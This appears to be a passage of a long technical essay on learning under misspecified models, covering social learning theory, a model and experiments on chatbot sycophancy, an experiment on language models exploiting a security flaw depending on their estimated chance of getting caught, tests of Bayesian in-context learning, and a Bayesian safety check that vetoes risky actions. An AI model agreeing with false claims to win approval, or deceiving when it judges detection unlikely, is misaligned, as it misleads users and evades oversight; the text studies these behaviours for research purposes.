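A small error is harmless if informative evidence keeps arriving at a steady rate. *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models* (Bohren and Hauser, 2021) gives a simple criterion for the long-run beliefs of people who misread evidence or each other. An earlier version, *Social Learning with Model Misspecification* (2018), considers two possible states of the world and assumes that either informative public signals keep arriving or some people always act on their private evidence alone. It also assumes that everyone who learns from the record knows this source of information exists. Under some further conditions, people then learn the true state with probability one if their predictions about choices and signals when everyone is certain fall within some positive margin of error.

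Such a margin exists because, when the model is correct, the log odds move towards the truth at an average rate that doesn't fall to zero as beliefs approach either certainty. A small change in the model changes this rate only slightly and cannot reverse its direction, so tiny errors in each period don't add up over an infinite future. With slow learning, the rate does fall to zero at certainty, so even a tiny error can reverse its direction near certainty.

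People can sometimes learn the truth despite a large bias. In one of Bohren and Hauser's examples, people choose between two answers, L and R, and read their private evidence as favouring R more than it does. Evidence that justifies a probability $s$ for R seems to them to justify $s^\nu$, where $\nu$ is below 1, and they assume that everyone reads evidence correctly. Suppose the right answer is L, three quarters of private signals point to it, and 10% of people ignore what others do. With the distribution of evidence that Bohren and Hauser use in an illustration, those who learn from others still reach the truth if $\nu$ is above about 0.61, a value at which people take neutral evidence to justify a 65% probability for R. Between 0.52 and 0.61 their beliefs cycle, and below 0.52 they become certain of R.

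Some large errors don't change what a learner becomes certain of. For example, counting every public signal twice doubles a learner's log odds, which only changes how fast it becomes certain. Such errors can do harm when people also learn from each other's choices. Bohren and Hauser find that severe overreaction to private signals can then make beliefs cycle, and that severe underreaction can make people certain of the wrong answer. They also show that people with sufficiently different models can become certain of opposite answers while observing one another.

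Occasional private signals of unlimited strength are enough for people with a correct model to learn the truth, but they don't satisfy Bohren and Hauser's assumptions. As people approach certainty, signals strong enough to change their choices become too rare to keep those choices informative.

The two results can be reconciled if the learner that works for feedback also receives a little without effort. For abilities of 0.2 and 0.6, extra feedback equivalent to an effort of 0.05 keeps total effort above the range where the false hypothesis fits better, so the learner reaches the truth, if the base-rate error is below about 0.01. If the error is larger, the learner still becomes certain of the false ability. Frick and colleagues suggest that public signals, or preventing some people from seeing others' choices, could similarly protect people who learn from each other's choices. The amount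 of either that is needed depends on the size of the error.

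## A chatbot trained on approval

Developers train chatbots partly by asking people which answers they prefer and rewarding the chatbot for answers of that kind, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chatbots trained this way tend to agree with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models sycophancy as misspecified learning. The chatbot in the model has a wrong idea of what earns approval and, like the overconfident worker, learns only from the data its own behaviour produces.

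### Deleting actions

Xu and colleagues bound the chatbot's long-run behaviour using the narrowing procedure from Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (2025), the same procedure that excluded neither of the seller's prices. In each round, the observer keeps an action only if it is optimal under the best fit to data from some mix of the actions not yet deleted. Deleting actions may allow further deletions, because fewer actions produce fewer kinds of data and so justify fewer beliefs.

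For the worker who can choose an effort of 0.55, 0.7 or 1, the best-fitting return lies between 0.608 and 0.667, whatever mix of the three the worker chooses. For returns in that range, the best effort is 0.55 or 0.7, so the observer deletes 1. With the remaining two efforts, the best-fitting return lies between 0.608 and 0.630. Each effort is still best for some return in that range, so the procedure stops.

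Esponda and Pouzo guarantee that, with probability one, every action the learner takes infinitely often survives elimination. The proof is short when there are finitely many actions. As in the seller's case, the learner's beliefs eventually stay close to the best fit for its action frequencies so far. If no such best fit justifies an action, the learner eventually stops taking it, and that action's share of all actions goes to zero. The frequencies are then nearly a mix of the remaining actions alone, so the same argument applies to the next round of elimination.

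If only one action survives, the learner settles on it with probability one. If several survive, the theorem does not imply that the learner will keep taking all of them. Frick and colleagues eliminate hypotheses in a similar way, but their method requires choices to vary smoothly with beliefs. As Esponda and Pouzo point out, eliminating actions does not require this, so it also works for a learner with only two options.

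### Agreeing or correcting

In Xu and colleagues' model, a user states a false belief, the agent either agrees or corrects it, and the user approves or disapproves. The true chance of approval is $p_A$ for agreeing and $p_C$ for correcting. The agent tries to maximize approval, but it considers only hypotheses in which these two chances add up to one. Under hypothesis $\theta$, a number from 0 to 1, agreeing wins approval with probability $\theta$ and correcting with probability $1-\theta$. The agent is therefore misspecified unless $p_A + p_C = 1$.

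Under hypothesis $\theta$, the user approves of an agreement with probability $\theta$ and disapproves of a correction with the same probability. The agent counts either event as a point for agreeing, and the other two possible events as points for correcting. It is in effect estimating the bias of a single coin, so the best fit is the true share of points that go to agreeing. If the agent agrees in a share $\sigma$ of turns, this is

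$$\theta(\sigma)=\sigma\,p_A+(1-\sigma)(1-p_C).$$

The agent agrees when its estimate of $\theta$ is above one half and corrects when it is below. Each approval rate can also be above or below one half, which gives four regions. The table gives an example of each region.

| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Points for agreeing, if it always agrees | Points for agreeing, if it always corrects | Long-run behaviour |
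|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 70% | 60% | always agrees |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 40% | 30% | always corrects |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 60% | 20% | settles on either |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 30% | 60% | switches forever |

In the first two rows, the observer can delete one action and predict the other with certainty. Both actions survive in the last two rows, so the observer can't use deletion to predict which one the agent will take. Correcting is the only action that survives when more than half of corrections and fewer than half of agreements win approval. An agent that knew both rates would correct whenever corrections won approval more often than agreements.

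With rates of 0.6 and 0.8, the best fit is above one half when $\sigma$ exceeds 0.75. An agent that has agreed more than 75% of the time over a long history therefore keeps agreeing, and its share of agreements rises towards one. It becomes sure that $\theta$ is 0.6, which is the true approval rate for agreements. It also believes that only 40% of corrections would win approval, when the true figure is 80%.

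Even plenty of data on corrections may not stop the agent from returning to agreement. Suppose it has corrected users in 240,000 of a million turns, and 80% of those corrections won approval. It has still counted 504,000 points for agreeing and 496,000 for correcting, so it goes back to agreeing. Caring about the future would make no difference, because the agent believes that agreeing is exactly as informative about $\theta$ as correcting, and so it has no reason to experiment.

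A new agent may settle on either action. With a uniform prior and random tie-breaking, it has about a 23% chance of ending up agreeing forever. A prior that gives agreeing five extra points raises this chance to 90%. An observer who knows the approval rates but not the prior can say only that the agent will eventually stick to one action.

With rates of 0.3 and 0.4, each action produces evidence for the other, so the agent keeps switching between them forever. By Esponda and colleagues' method for action frequencies, its share of agreements converges to one third, where the points balance. Agreeing a third of the time is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, like the seller's mix of prices. Xu and colleagues describe this region as having no equilibrium because they consider only equilibria in which the agent always takes the same action. The agent wins approval in 36.7% of turns, compared with the 40%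 it would win by always correcting.

This agent could discover its error by keeping a separate tally for each action, because its model predicts 50% approval for both. The agent that always agrees could not discover its error this way, because its prediction for agreeing is correct. Formenti's equilibrium concept, unlike Berk–Nash equilibrium, requires a learner's hypotheses to match the feedback from every action the learner takes. Always agreeing meets this requirement, but mixing agreement with correction does not.

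Xu and colleagues apply the same algebra to hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. They replace the choice between agreeing and correcting with a choice between a fluent falsehood and a less polished truth.

### Experiments on six language models

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models released in 2024 and 2025: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In each turn, the model read a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and chose either to agree or to correct it. A program then drew a score of 0 or 1, using the approval rate for that choice. The researchers instructed the models to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to look at what had actually earned rewards. They showed each model its last ten questions, choices and scores, but never the approval rates.

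The researchers tried a ten-by-ten grid of approval rates, with ten runs of 50 turns at each point. Including a second experiment on deception, they did more than 30,000 runs and 1.5 million turns. They measured how often each model agreed in the last fifth of a run's turns, and how often it changed its choice from one turn to the next.

The results broadly match the predicted regions. When corrections had a high approval rate and agreements a low one, the median rate of agreeing was close to zero for all six models. When these approval rates were reversed, the models almost always agreed. When both rates were high, the rate of agreeing varied widely, and when both were low, the models switched most often.

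Much of this would also happen without the assumed misspecification. In the first two regions, an agent that knew the rates would behave the same way. Where both rates are high, agreeing and correcting are each the better action at about half of the grid points. An agent that always chose the better action would therefore agree every time at some points and never at others, which is the most variation possible. Xu and colleagues instead take the wide variation in this region as a sign of two stable outcomes. A more informative test would keep the rates at 0.6 and 0.8 and check whether runs that start with many agreements also end with many.

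The switching is better evidence against an agent that knows the rates, because such an agent would never switch. But a much simpler rule, which repeats a choice that scored 1 and changes after a 0, also produces the most switching when both rates are low. At rates of 0.3 and 0.4, this rule switches in about 65% of turns, while the misspecified Bayesian, with a full memory and random tie-breaking, switches in about 24%. The ranking of the regions therefore can't separate the two explanations, but the switching rate could help to do so.

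The ten-turn memory also matters, since the theorem assumes a learner that remembers everything. Suppose an agent has exactly the assumed model but sees only its last ten turns. If it keeps agreeing at an approval rate of 0.6, any stretch of ten turns has about a 17% chance of containing more disapprovals than approvals, which would make it switch to correcting. If it keeps correcting at a rate of 0.8, the chance of such a stretch is below 1%. The agent would usually switch from agreeing to correcting within a few dozen turns, and over a long run it would mostly correct. If language models stay stuck on agreeing for longer than this, the cause must be something other than the assumed model.

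An agent with a correct model can also get stuck, so getting stuck isn't a sign of misspecification. Xu and colleagues use an agent that already knows both approval rates as their comparison, which doesn't separate the effect of wrong hypotheses from the effect of not having learned enough yet. Consider an agent that treats the two rates as separate unknowns, starts with a uniform prior for each, and always takes the action that looks better. If agreeing wins approval at a rate of 0.6 and correcting at 0.8, at least one in ten such agents never tries correcting. Its early agreements win approval often enough that agreeing keeps looking better than correcting, which it expects to win approval only half the time. The overconfident worker could get stuck in the same way even with a correct model.

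The misspecified agent differs from an agent with separate rates in how it interprets a record that contains both actions. Suppose the record has eight agreements, six of them approved, and two corrections, both approved. The misspecified agent counts six points for agreeing and four for correcting, so it agrees. The agent with separate rates estimates 70% for agreeing and 75% for correcting, so it corrects. Researchers could give language models many such records and see which action they choose.

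### The chance of getting caught

Xu and colleagues' second model concerns deception. The agent can exploit a security flaw or honestly report it. Reporting always pays 10, and exploiting pays 100 if nobody notices and −100 if the agent gets caught. Exploiting is worthwhile if the agent thinks the chance of getting caught is below

$$\frac{100-10}{100-(-100)}=0.45.$$

The agent's belief about the risk must lie within some interval. If it exploits, the best-fitting belief is the point in the interval closest to the true risk. If it always reports, it learns nothing about the risk, so every belief in the interval fits equally well. Only exploiting survives the deletions when the whole interval lies below 0.45, however high the true risk, and only reporting survives when the whole interval lies above 0.45.

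If the interval includes values on both sides of 0.45, both actions survive the deletions. Exploiting survives because an optimistic belief still fits the data of an agent that only reports, but a Bayesian doesn't become optimistic without data. Suppose the true risk is above 0.45 and the agent cares only about the current turn. If it kept exploiting, its estimate would eventually rise above 0.45 and it would stop. It would then get no new evidence to make it start again, so this agent is certain to give up exploiting even though the deletions don't rule it out. Jin proves that an agent can settle only on an action justified by its simplest best-fitting hypotheses, but this doesn't narrow down the beliefs of an agent that only reports, because every estimate of the risk is then equally simple.

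The researchers set the models' beliefs by prompt. One prompt told the model that it put the risk below 10% and would "rarely update this belief, even after failures". Another put the risk above 90% and made safety the highest priority. A third told the model to use the observed frequency of getting caught but to keep its estimate between 10% and 60%. The researchers tested each prompt at 11 levels of true risk, with ten runs of 50 turns at each level.

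Models with the first prompt exploited nearly every time, even when they were certain to get caught, while models with the second almost never did, even when there was no risk. These results mainly show that the models followed instructions. They aren't evidence about what models come to believe from experience, and the second prompt also changed the model's goals. With the third prompt, models exploited less as the true risk rose, but often continued after it passed 45%. Their short memory may explain this, since after ten reports in a row the record no longer includes any time they got caught.

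An agent that really held the first belief would have strong grounds to doubt it. If the chance of getting caught were at most 10%, the chance of getting caught ten times in a row would be at most one in ten billion.

### Approval in actual training

No real chatbot is known to use the one-parameter model, and some evidence counts against Xu and colleagues' interpretation of it, that the agent can't represent honesty and agreement as independent concepts. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) finds that when models give in to users on factual questions, their written reasoning most often supports another answer, or none, and then abruptly ends with the user's. This suggests that the models represent the truth and the user's opinion separately. But it doesn't refute the formal assumption, which is about approval. A chatbot could know that the earth is round and still assume that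 approval of agreement means disapproval of correction.

A single scale from agreeing to correcting also leaves out other ways to please people. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which a model demonstrably knew the right answer, and argues that agreeing with a false claim and flattering the user are distinct behaviours. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work without changing position. A chatbot can therefore correct a claim and win approval by praising the person who made it.

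The experiments also do not show whether training works as described in the model, because the language models' weights never changed. Xu and colleagues treat the growing record in the prompt as a stand-in for belief updating, which may be reasonable for an agent that keeps a log of feedback and acts on it. RLHF instead changes the weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse that process. Developers typically fit a reward score $r$ to people's choices between pairs of answers, and then train the chatbot to earn a high score without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes. With one answer that agrees and one that corrects,

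$$\text{new odds of agreeing}=\text{old odds}\times e^{\beta(r_A-r_C)}.$$

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so a reward of one half is not special. Suppose the rewards are 0.6 for agreeing and 0.8 for correcting, and the chatbot agrees 90% of the time before training. After training, it agrees 55% of the time with $\beta=10$ and 14% with $\beta=20$. Xu and colleagues' agent would have kept agreeing. With rewards of 0.3 and 0.4, training again reduces agreement, and no cycle appears.

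When there are many possible answers of each kind, weak training increases sycophancy if agreeing answers get higher rewards on average than corrections. Strong training can increase it even when agreeing answers get lower rewards on average, if a few of them get extremely high rewards. The effect nearly vanishes when the chatbot is already almost certain to agree or almost certain to correct the user. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, gaps in reward were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. Their account assumes that training reaches its ideal result, but it starts from the procedure developers use and explains growing sycophancy without assuming any false belief about approval. It is the more convincing of the two explanations of RLHF.

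### Restricting what an agent can believe

Xu and colleagues define a system as safe if no unsafe action survives the deletions. For the agent that seeks approval, checking this requires knowing the true approval rates, which the agent gets wrong. In the deception model, the system is safe if the agent cannot believe the risk is below 0.45. They therefore propose shaping what an agent can believe, which they call subjective model engineering, and consider this more robust than adjusting rewards.

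They suggest three ways to do it. Developers could add a separate risk-assessment module whose estimates cannot fall below a floor, include more examples of failure and caution in the training data, or remove the parts of a network that encode a low chance of detection. The experiments tested only prompts, not these methods. Changing the training data would also make optimistic beliefs only improbable, not impossible, so enough evidence could still bring them back.

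Within the deception model, the guarantee from a floor holds for any true risk, but it depends on the payoffs. A floor of 0.5 is high enough when a successful exploit earns a reward of 100. If the reward were 1,000, exploiting would be worthwhile at any risk below 0.9, and the same agent could exploit. The floor must get closer to 1 as the reward grows, so the designer needs to know the largest reward the agent will ever face.

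The floor is also a deliberate misspecification, since the agent will overestimate the risk wherever the true risk is below the floor. If the floor applies to every action, the agent will refuse useful actions that are nearly safe. Applying it only to deceptive actions requires a reliable way to recognise deception, including in situations the designer did not foresee. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of a similar drawback in language models and argues that efforts to reduce sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to update.

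The agent that seeks approval has the opposite problem, too few hypotheses. If it could have considered separate approval rates for agreeing and correcting, it would have learned from its 240,000 corrections that correcting wins approval more often. But a better model of approval does not make an agent honest. If agreeing won approval 80% of the time and correcting 60%, an agent that knew this would always agree, whereas the misspecified agent might settle on correcting.

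## Language models and other trained predictors: do they update as the theorems assume

Xu and colleagues gave the chatbot in their model a list of hypotheses. A real language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and nobody gave it such a list or programmed it to apply Bayes' rule. Before applying Berk's theorem to it, an observer must find out whether it behaves as if it had a hypothesis class and updated by Bayes' rule.

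### A prior that comes from training

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt while their weights stay the same, which is known as in-context learning. Bayesian inference offers a natural explanation. Suppose that each training sequence arises in two steps: chance picks a task $\theta$ from some distribution, and the task then generates the data. The predictor with the lowest possible average log loss gives each observation its true conditional probability, which is

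$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\;p(x_{n+1}\mid\theta,x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

This is the forecast of a Bayesian whose prior is the distribution of tasks in training. If a network were trained to perfection on flips of two kinds of coin, half with a 75% chance of heads and half with a 25% chance, it would make the same forecasts as the learner that considers only those two biases. On a coin with a 60% chance of heads, its forecast for heads would end up near 75%.

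In 2021, Xie and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a network trained perfectly on data from a process with hidden, changing states. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) reviews it along with several similar accounts. If the explanation were exact, an observer could determine a model's hypothesis class from its training data.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this on small transformers, the type of network that most language models use. Each task was a vector $w$ of eight numbers. Each example paired eight random inputs $x$ with a target $y=w\cdot x$ plus noise with variance 0.25, and a prompt held up to 16 examples. The researchers drew $M$ vectors at random, trained a network on those tasks alone, and compared its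 predictions with those of two Bayesian predictors.

- One considers only the $M$ training vectors. It starts with equal probabilities, weights each vector $w_i$ in proportion to $\exp\left(-2\sum_j (y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\right)$, and predicts with the weighted average. No predictor does better on the training tasks.
- The other has a normal prior over all possible vectors. Its predictions are those of ridge regression, which fits by least squares but pulls the estimates slightly towards zero. No predictor does better on new tasks.

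The Bayesian with the short list is misspecified on a new task. The KL divergence of a training vector from the new one is twice the squared distance between them, so this learner settles on the nearest training vector. For example, suppose tasks had one number instead of eight, training used only the values 2 and −1, and the new task's value was 1. The divergences would be 2 and 8, so each example would typically multiply the odds in favour of 2 by $e^6$, or about 400. Ridge regression would instead estimate the value as about 0.98 on average after 16 examples.

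With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the short-list Bayesian, predicting well on training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. The short-list Bayesian's predictions also moved that way as its list grew, but much more slowly. Below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, more training on the same tasks brought the network closer to the short-list Bayesian. Above the threshold, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the short-list Bayesian would have had a lower training loss.

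Too little training doesn't seem to explain the threshold. For a smaller network it was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and four times as much training did not change it. Each doubling of the vectors' length only roughly doubled the threshold, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with length.

Above the threshold, the network still resembles a Bayesian whose hypothesis class is wider than the set of tasks it was trained on. An observer who derived the class from the training data would have made it too narrow. Raventós and colleagues suspect that training itself favours certain solutions. For instance, a penalty on large weights lowered the threshold. The result is hard to apply to language because nobody has a good way to divide text into tasks and count them.

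### Testing a model against its own forecasts

An observer can test for Bayesian updating without knowing the hypothesis class or the prior. If a Bayesian treats the data as independent draws from one fixed but unknown source, its forecasts are a martingale under its own probabilities. An observer can check a language model for this property using data the model generates, because those data follow the model's own law. Real data are usually little help because they follow a different law.

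Falck and colleagues gave models a list of coin flips, described in the prompt as independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Each model then continued the list, with every generated flip added to the prompt before the next. Later flips should have the same share of heads as earlier ones when averaged over 200 continuations, because a Bayesian does not expect its own forecast to rise or fall. If the average drifts, the model has learned from data it generated itself, which Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucinations".

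They made three checks and compared the results with those of a Bayesian with a uniform prior:

- whether the share of heads is the same in both halves of a continuation;
- whether each flip is as closely related to a flip several places later as to the next one;
- whether continuations resemble each other more as the number of real flips grows, with differences shrinking like $1/\sqrt n$.

These checks do not detect a wrong list of biases, since a misspecified Bayesian also agrees with its own forecasts. Some learners that are not Bayesian about a fixed coin also pass the first two checks. For example, a forecaster might move its forecast a tenth of the way towards 100% after each head and a tenth of the way towards 0% after each tail. By its own probabilities, its expected next forecast always equals its present one, but on a real coin its forecast never settles. The third check would detect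 this learner, because its uncertainty doesn't shrink as real flips accumulate.

The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3 in two sizes, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Given 50 real flips, most passed the first two checks on continuations of 25 flips. GPT-4 was the main exception, failing when the bias was 0.3 or 0.5, and the smaller GPT-3 also did badly. Failures were more common on continuations of 100 flips. When Llama 2 and Mistral continued a list of 100 flips for another 1,000, the share of heads (written as 1 in the prompt) kept rising.

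Long continuations are a harsh test of any system that only approximates Bayes' rule. If a model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip, it would go wrong in 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip continuations. Falck and colleagues therefore put more weight on short continuations.

The models did worse with numbers from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a variance of 1. When the true mean was −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the comparison between the two halves. GPT-3.5 failed because the numbers it generated had a variance of only 0.711 (95% interval 0.680 to 0.742). A Bayesian who knows the noise variance is 1 must generate numbers with a variance above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the noise.

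On the third check, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst. They were the only models with extra training to follow instructions, which may have made their behaviour less Bayesian.

The drift shows that the model does not treat the flips as tosses of one fixed coin. It does not establish Falck and colleagues' broader conclusion that in-context learning is not Bayesian. A language model assigns a probability to every possible sequence, and each of its forecasts is a conditional probability under that assignment, so in this sense it always updates by Bayes' rule. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin might change, or that someone had typed the list by hand, could fail the same checks. The result is still a problem for an observer, because the prompt described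 the right hypothesis class in plain words and the models did not adopt it.

### Newer coin-flip tests

Later studies report better updating but find other errors. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) report in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that language models often start with a biased prior about a coin, then broadly follow Bayes' rule as flips accumulate. Most of the remaining error comes from the prior rather than the updating. The flips in the prompt also outweigh an explicit statement of the coin's bias, so an observer can't set a model's prior just by telling it what to believe.

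*BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 flips, one per turn, of coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. After each flip, it asked for a prediction of the next one and compared the model's probability for heads with Laplace's rule. Forecasts usually moved in the right direction, and larger models separated the three coins more clearly. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

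A biased starting point cannot easily explain that overconfidence. Suppose a model gives heads a 95% chance after 75 heads in 100 flips and a 5% chance after 25. Laplace's rule gives 74.5% and 25.5%. No beta prior, the usual smooth choice for a coin's bias, produces both of the model's forecasts, but a learner that considers only biases of 0.05 and 0.95 would, because it settles on whichever fits better.

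Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompt, which asked the model to "Predict the next flip" and offered heads and tails as answers. If heads is more likely than tails, the best single guess is always heads, so a model could estimate the bias perfectly and still put nearly all its probability on "heads". Asking for the coin's bias as a percentage would help distinguish these explanations.

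Neither study overturns the results of Falck and colleagues, because both compare a model with a reference Bayesian on real flips, while Falck and colleagues check it against its own continuations. The newer work gives a better idea of where the errors lie. An observer can expect a current model's forecast to move in the right direction as evidence comes in, but can't yet rely on how far it will move.

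### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Even perfect forecasts don't establish what a model has learned about the world. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. The simulation followed Newton's laws, and the network received only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in position for solar systems that were not in its training data.

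The researchers used an inductive bias probe to test whether the transformer had also learned Newtonian mechanics. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way when a few data points allow many. The probe trains the transformer further on small new datasets in which the answer depends only on the system's true state, here the masses and the relative positions and velocities. A network that relied on this state should generalise similarly for systems in similar states. Across 100 such datasets, the transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

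The researchers then trained the network to predict the force on each planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 solar systems, then used a program that searches for formulas to fit a law to its predictions. The true force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The program found a different incorrect law for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When applied to a comparison model that received the true state as input, the program found the correct law every time.

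Part of this test seems unfair, because the force is proportional to the planet's mass, and orbits contain little information about that mass. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, since a heavier planet is pulled harder but is also harder to move. But this does not explain why three of the five laws left out distance, which the network could work out from the positions.

The same identification problem affects any predictor. Training rewards only predictions, so internal models that predict the training data equally well tie for best fit, however much they differ otherwise. A new task, such as predicting forces, would help distinguish between them, as a change of effort would for the overconfident worker.

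Vafa and colleagues found a more specific version of the problem in networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The networks' top choices were legal about 90% of the time. The probe measured how consistently a network gave the same answer for games that had reached the same position, and how well it told different positions apart. In all five types of network, the versions trained on Othello were worse at telling positions apart than untrained ones. A likely reason is that the trained networks tended to treat different positions as the same when those positions allowed the same moves. When the researchers trained one network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one.

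The probe measures how a network generalises after further training, so it does not rule out that the network represents the true state somewhere but fails to use it. But networks that scored better on the probe also learned other facts about the Othello board more easily. Building the right assumptions into a network can also help. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered the law of gravity from orbits.

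### What beliefs alone reveal

Suppose an observer could see a learner's beliefs exactly. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, shows that they would still say very little about whether it is Bayesian. Many people share the same prior $\mu_0$ about some fact, each receives a private signal, and the observer sees everyone's new belief. Let $\bar\mu_1$ be the average of the new beliefs. Molavi proves that Bayes' rule with some model of the signals, right or wrong, can explain what happened exactly when there is a constant $c$ such that

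$$\bar\mu_1(D)\le c\,\mu_0(D)\quad\text{for every set } D \text{ of possibilities.}$$

When the list of possibilities is finite, people violate the condition only if they start believing in a possibility they had ruled out. If they had ruled nothing out, any pattern of new beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule.

In Molavi's example, everyone starts with a probability of 50%. A quarter of them move to 80%, and the rest become certain. Everyone has moved in the same direction, which looks like plain bias. But they could all be Bayesians who expected a signal that never came. The proof splits the prior into two parts,

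$$\mu_0=\frac1c\,\bar\mu_1+\left(1-\frac1c\right)\nu,$$

where $\nu$ is the belief that the missing signal would have produced. The average new belief here is 95%. With $c=2$, people thought there was an even chance of a signal that would have lowered their belief to 5%, and ½ × 95% + ½ × 5% = 50%.

A later version, Molavi's *Misspecified Bayesianism* (2025), finds that if the prior rules nothing out, Bayes' rule places essentially no restriction on new beliefs when the possibilities form a finite or compact set. The possible biases of a coin, from 0 to 1, form a compact set. On an unbounded set, Bayes' rule does exclude new beliefs that give extreme values far more weight than the prior did. If the prior is a bell curve with variance 1, the average new belief can't be a bell curve with variance 4, because far from the centre its density would exceed $c$ times the prior's, however large the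 constant $c$.

Molavi's construction can represent almost any learner as a misspecified Bayesian, but only for a single round of updating and after the fact. Berk's theorem needs the same hypotheses to work in every round, and only some biased learners meet that requirement. For example, a learner that squares every likelihood ratio, and so overreacts, acts like a Bayesian with one fixed wrong model. But a learner that moves only halfway from its prior to the correct posterior would need a new model each time its belief changed. Berk's theorem doesn't allow this, though the stability tests of Frick and colleagues do let a model vary with beliefs.

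Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, show what else the observer should ask for. An updating rule gives the learner's belief after each possible signal. A belief forecast gives the probabilities that the learner assigns, before the signal arrives, to its own possible future beliefs. Some misspecified model explains both together exactly when two conditions hold:

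- The forecast beliefs average to the present belief.
- The learner expects all the beliefs it can actually reach, and no others.

The model is then unique, apart from differences between signals that lead to the same belief. If $h_\omega(z)$ is the learner's probability for state $\omega$ after signal $z$, $\hat\rho(z)$ is the forecast probability of the belief that $z$ produces, and $p_\omega$ is the prior, then the learner must think that signal $z$ has probability $h_\omega(z)\hat\rho(z)/p_\omega$ in state $\omega$. This form assumes finitely many signals, each leading to a different belief. The people in Molavi's example violate the second condition by expecting a signal that never comes.

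An example with two learners shows why the forecast matters. Both think there is a 50% chance that a machine is faulty. A test can come back positive, unclear or negative, and both would respond identically to any given result.

| Result | Belief in a fault afterwards | Learner A's forecast | A's chance of this result if faulty | Learner B's forecast | B's chance of this result if faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
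| Positive | 90% | 40% | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Unclear | 50% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Negative | 10% | 40% | 8% | 10% | 2% |

If someone else runs the tests, A and B will always hold the same beliefs, because their models imply the same likelihood ratios. If they have to pay for tests, A may buy one when B does not, since A expects a clear result 80% of the time and B only 20%, and their beliefs can then diverge. The updating rule is enough to work out the path of a learner's beliefs on given data if the learner only watches, but an observer also needs the forecast if the learner chooses what to observe. Bohren and Hauser find that the forecast also matters when people learn from each other. In their analysis of confirmation bias, a person learning alone can end up with false beliefs whatever the forecast, but the forecast is crucial to the outcome among people who watch each other.

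Both components are unusually easy to obtain from a language model. The observer can feed it real data to see how it updates, and sample its continuations to obtain its forecast of its later beliefs. If its probability for heads is its estimate of a coin's fixed bias, the drift that Falck and colleagues found violates Bohren and Hauser's condition on averages. No model of a fixed coin, however wrong, can then explain both the language model's updates and its forecast.

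## A Bayesian safety check that must bound the chance of harm

Developers who cannot rely on a language model to update like a Bayesian could build a separate component that does, and use it to veto actions proposed by a more capable system. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out what such a component could guarantee. The component keeps a posterior over hypotheses about the world and calculates an upper bound on the chance of harm from each proposed action. It blocks any action whose bound is above a threshold.

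The check serves a larger programme, which its advocates call guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers can miss serious failures and real conditions drift away from test conditions. They want developers to combine three components:

- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world.
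- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the chance that it does not.

Even a flawless proof therefore gives little assurance of safety if the world model leaves out the danger. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety they would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data ranks low, a learned distribution over causal models ranks higher, and a model formally verified against the laws of physics ranks higher still. The top level uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The kind of Bayesian learning the check needs ranks near the middle.

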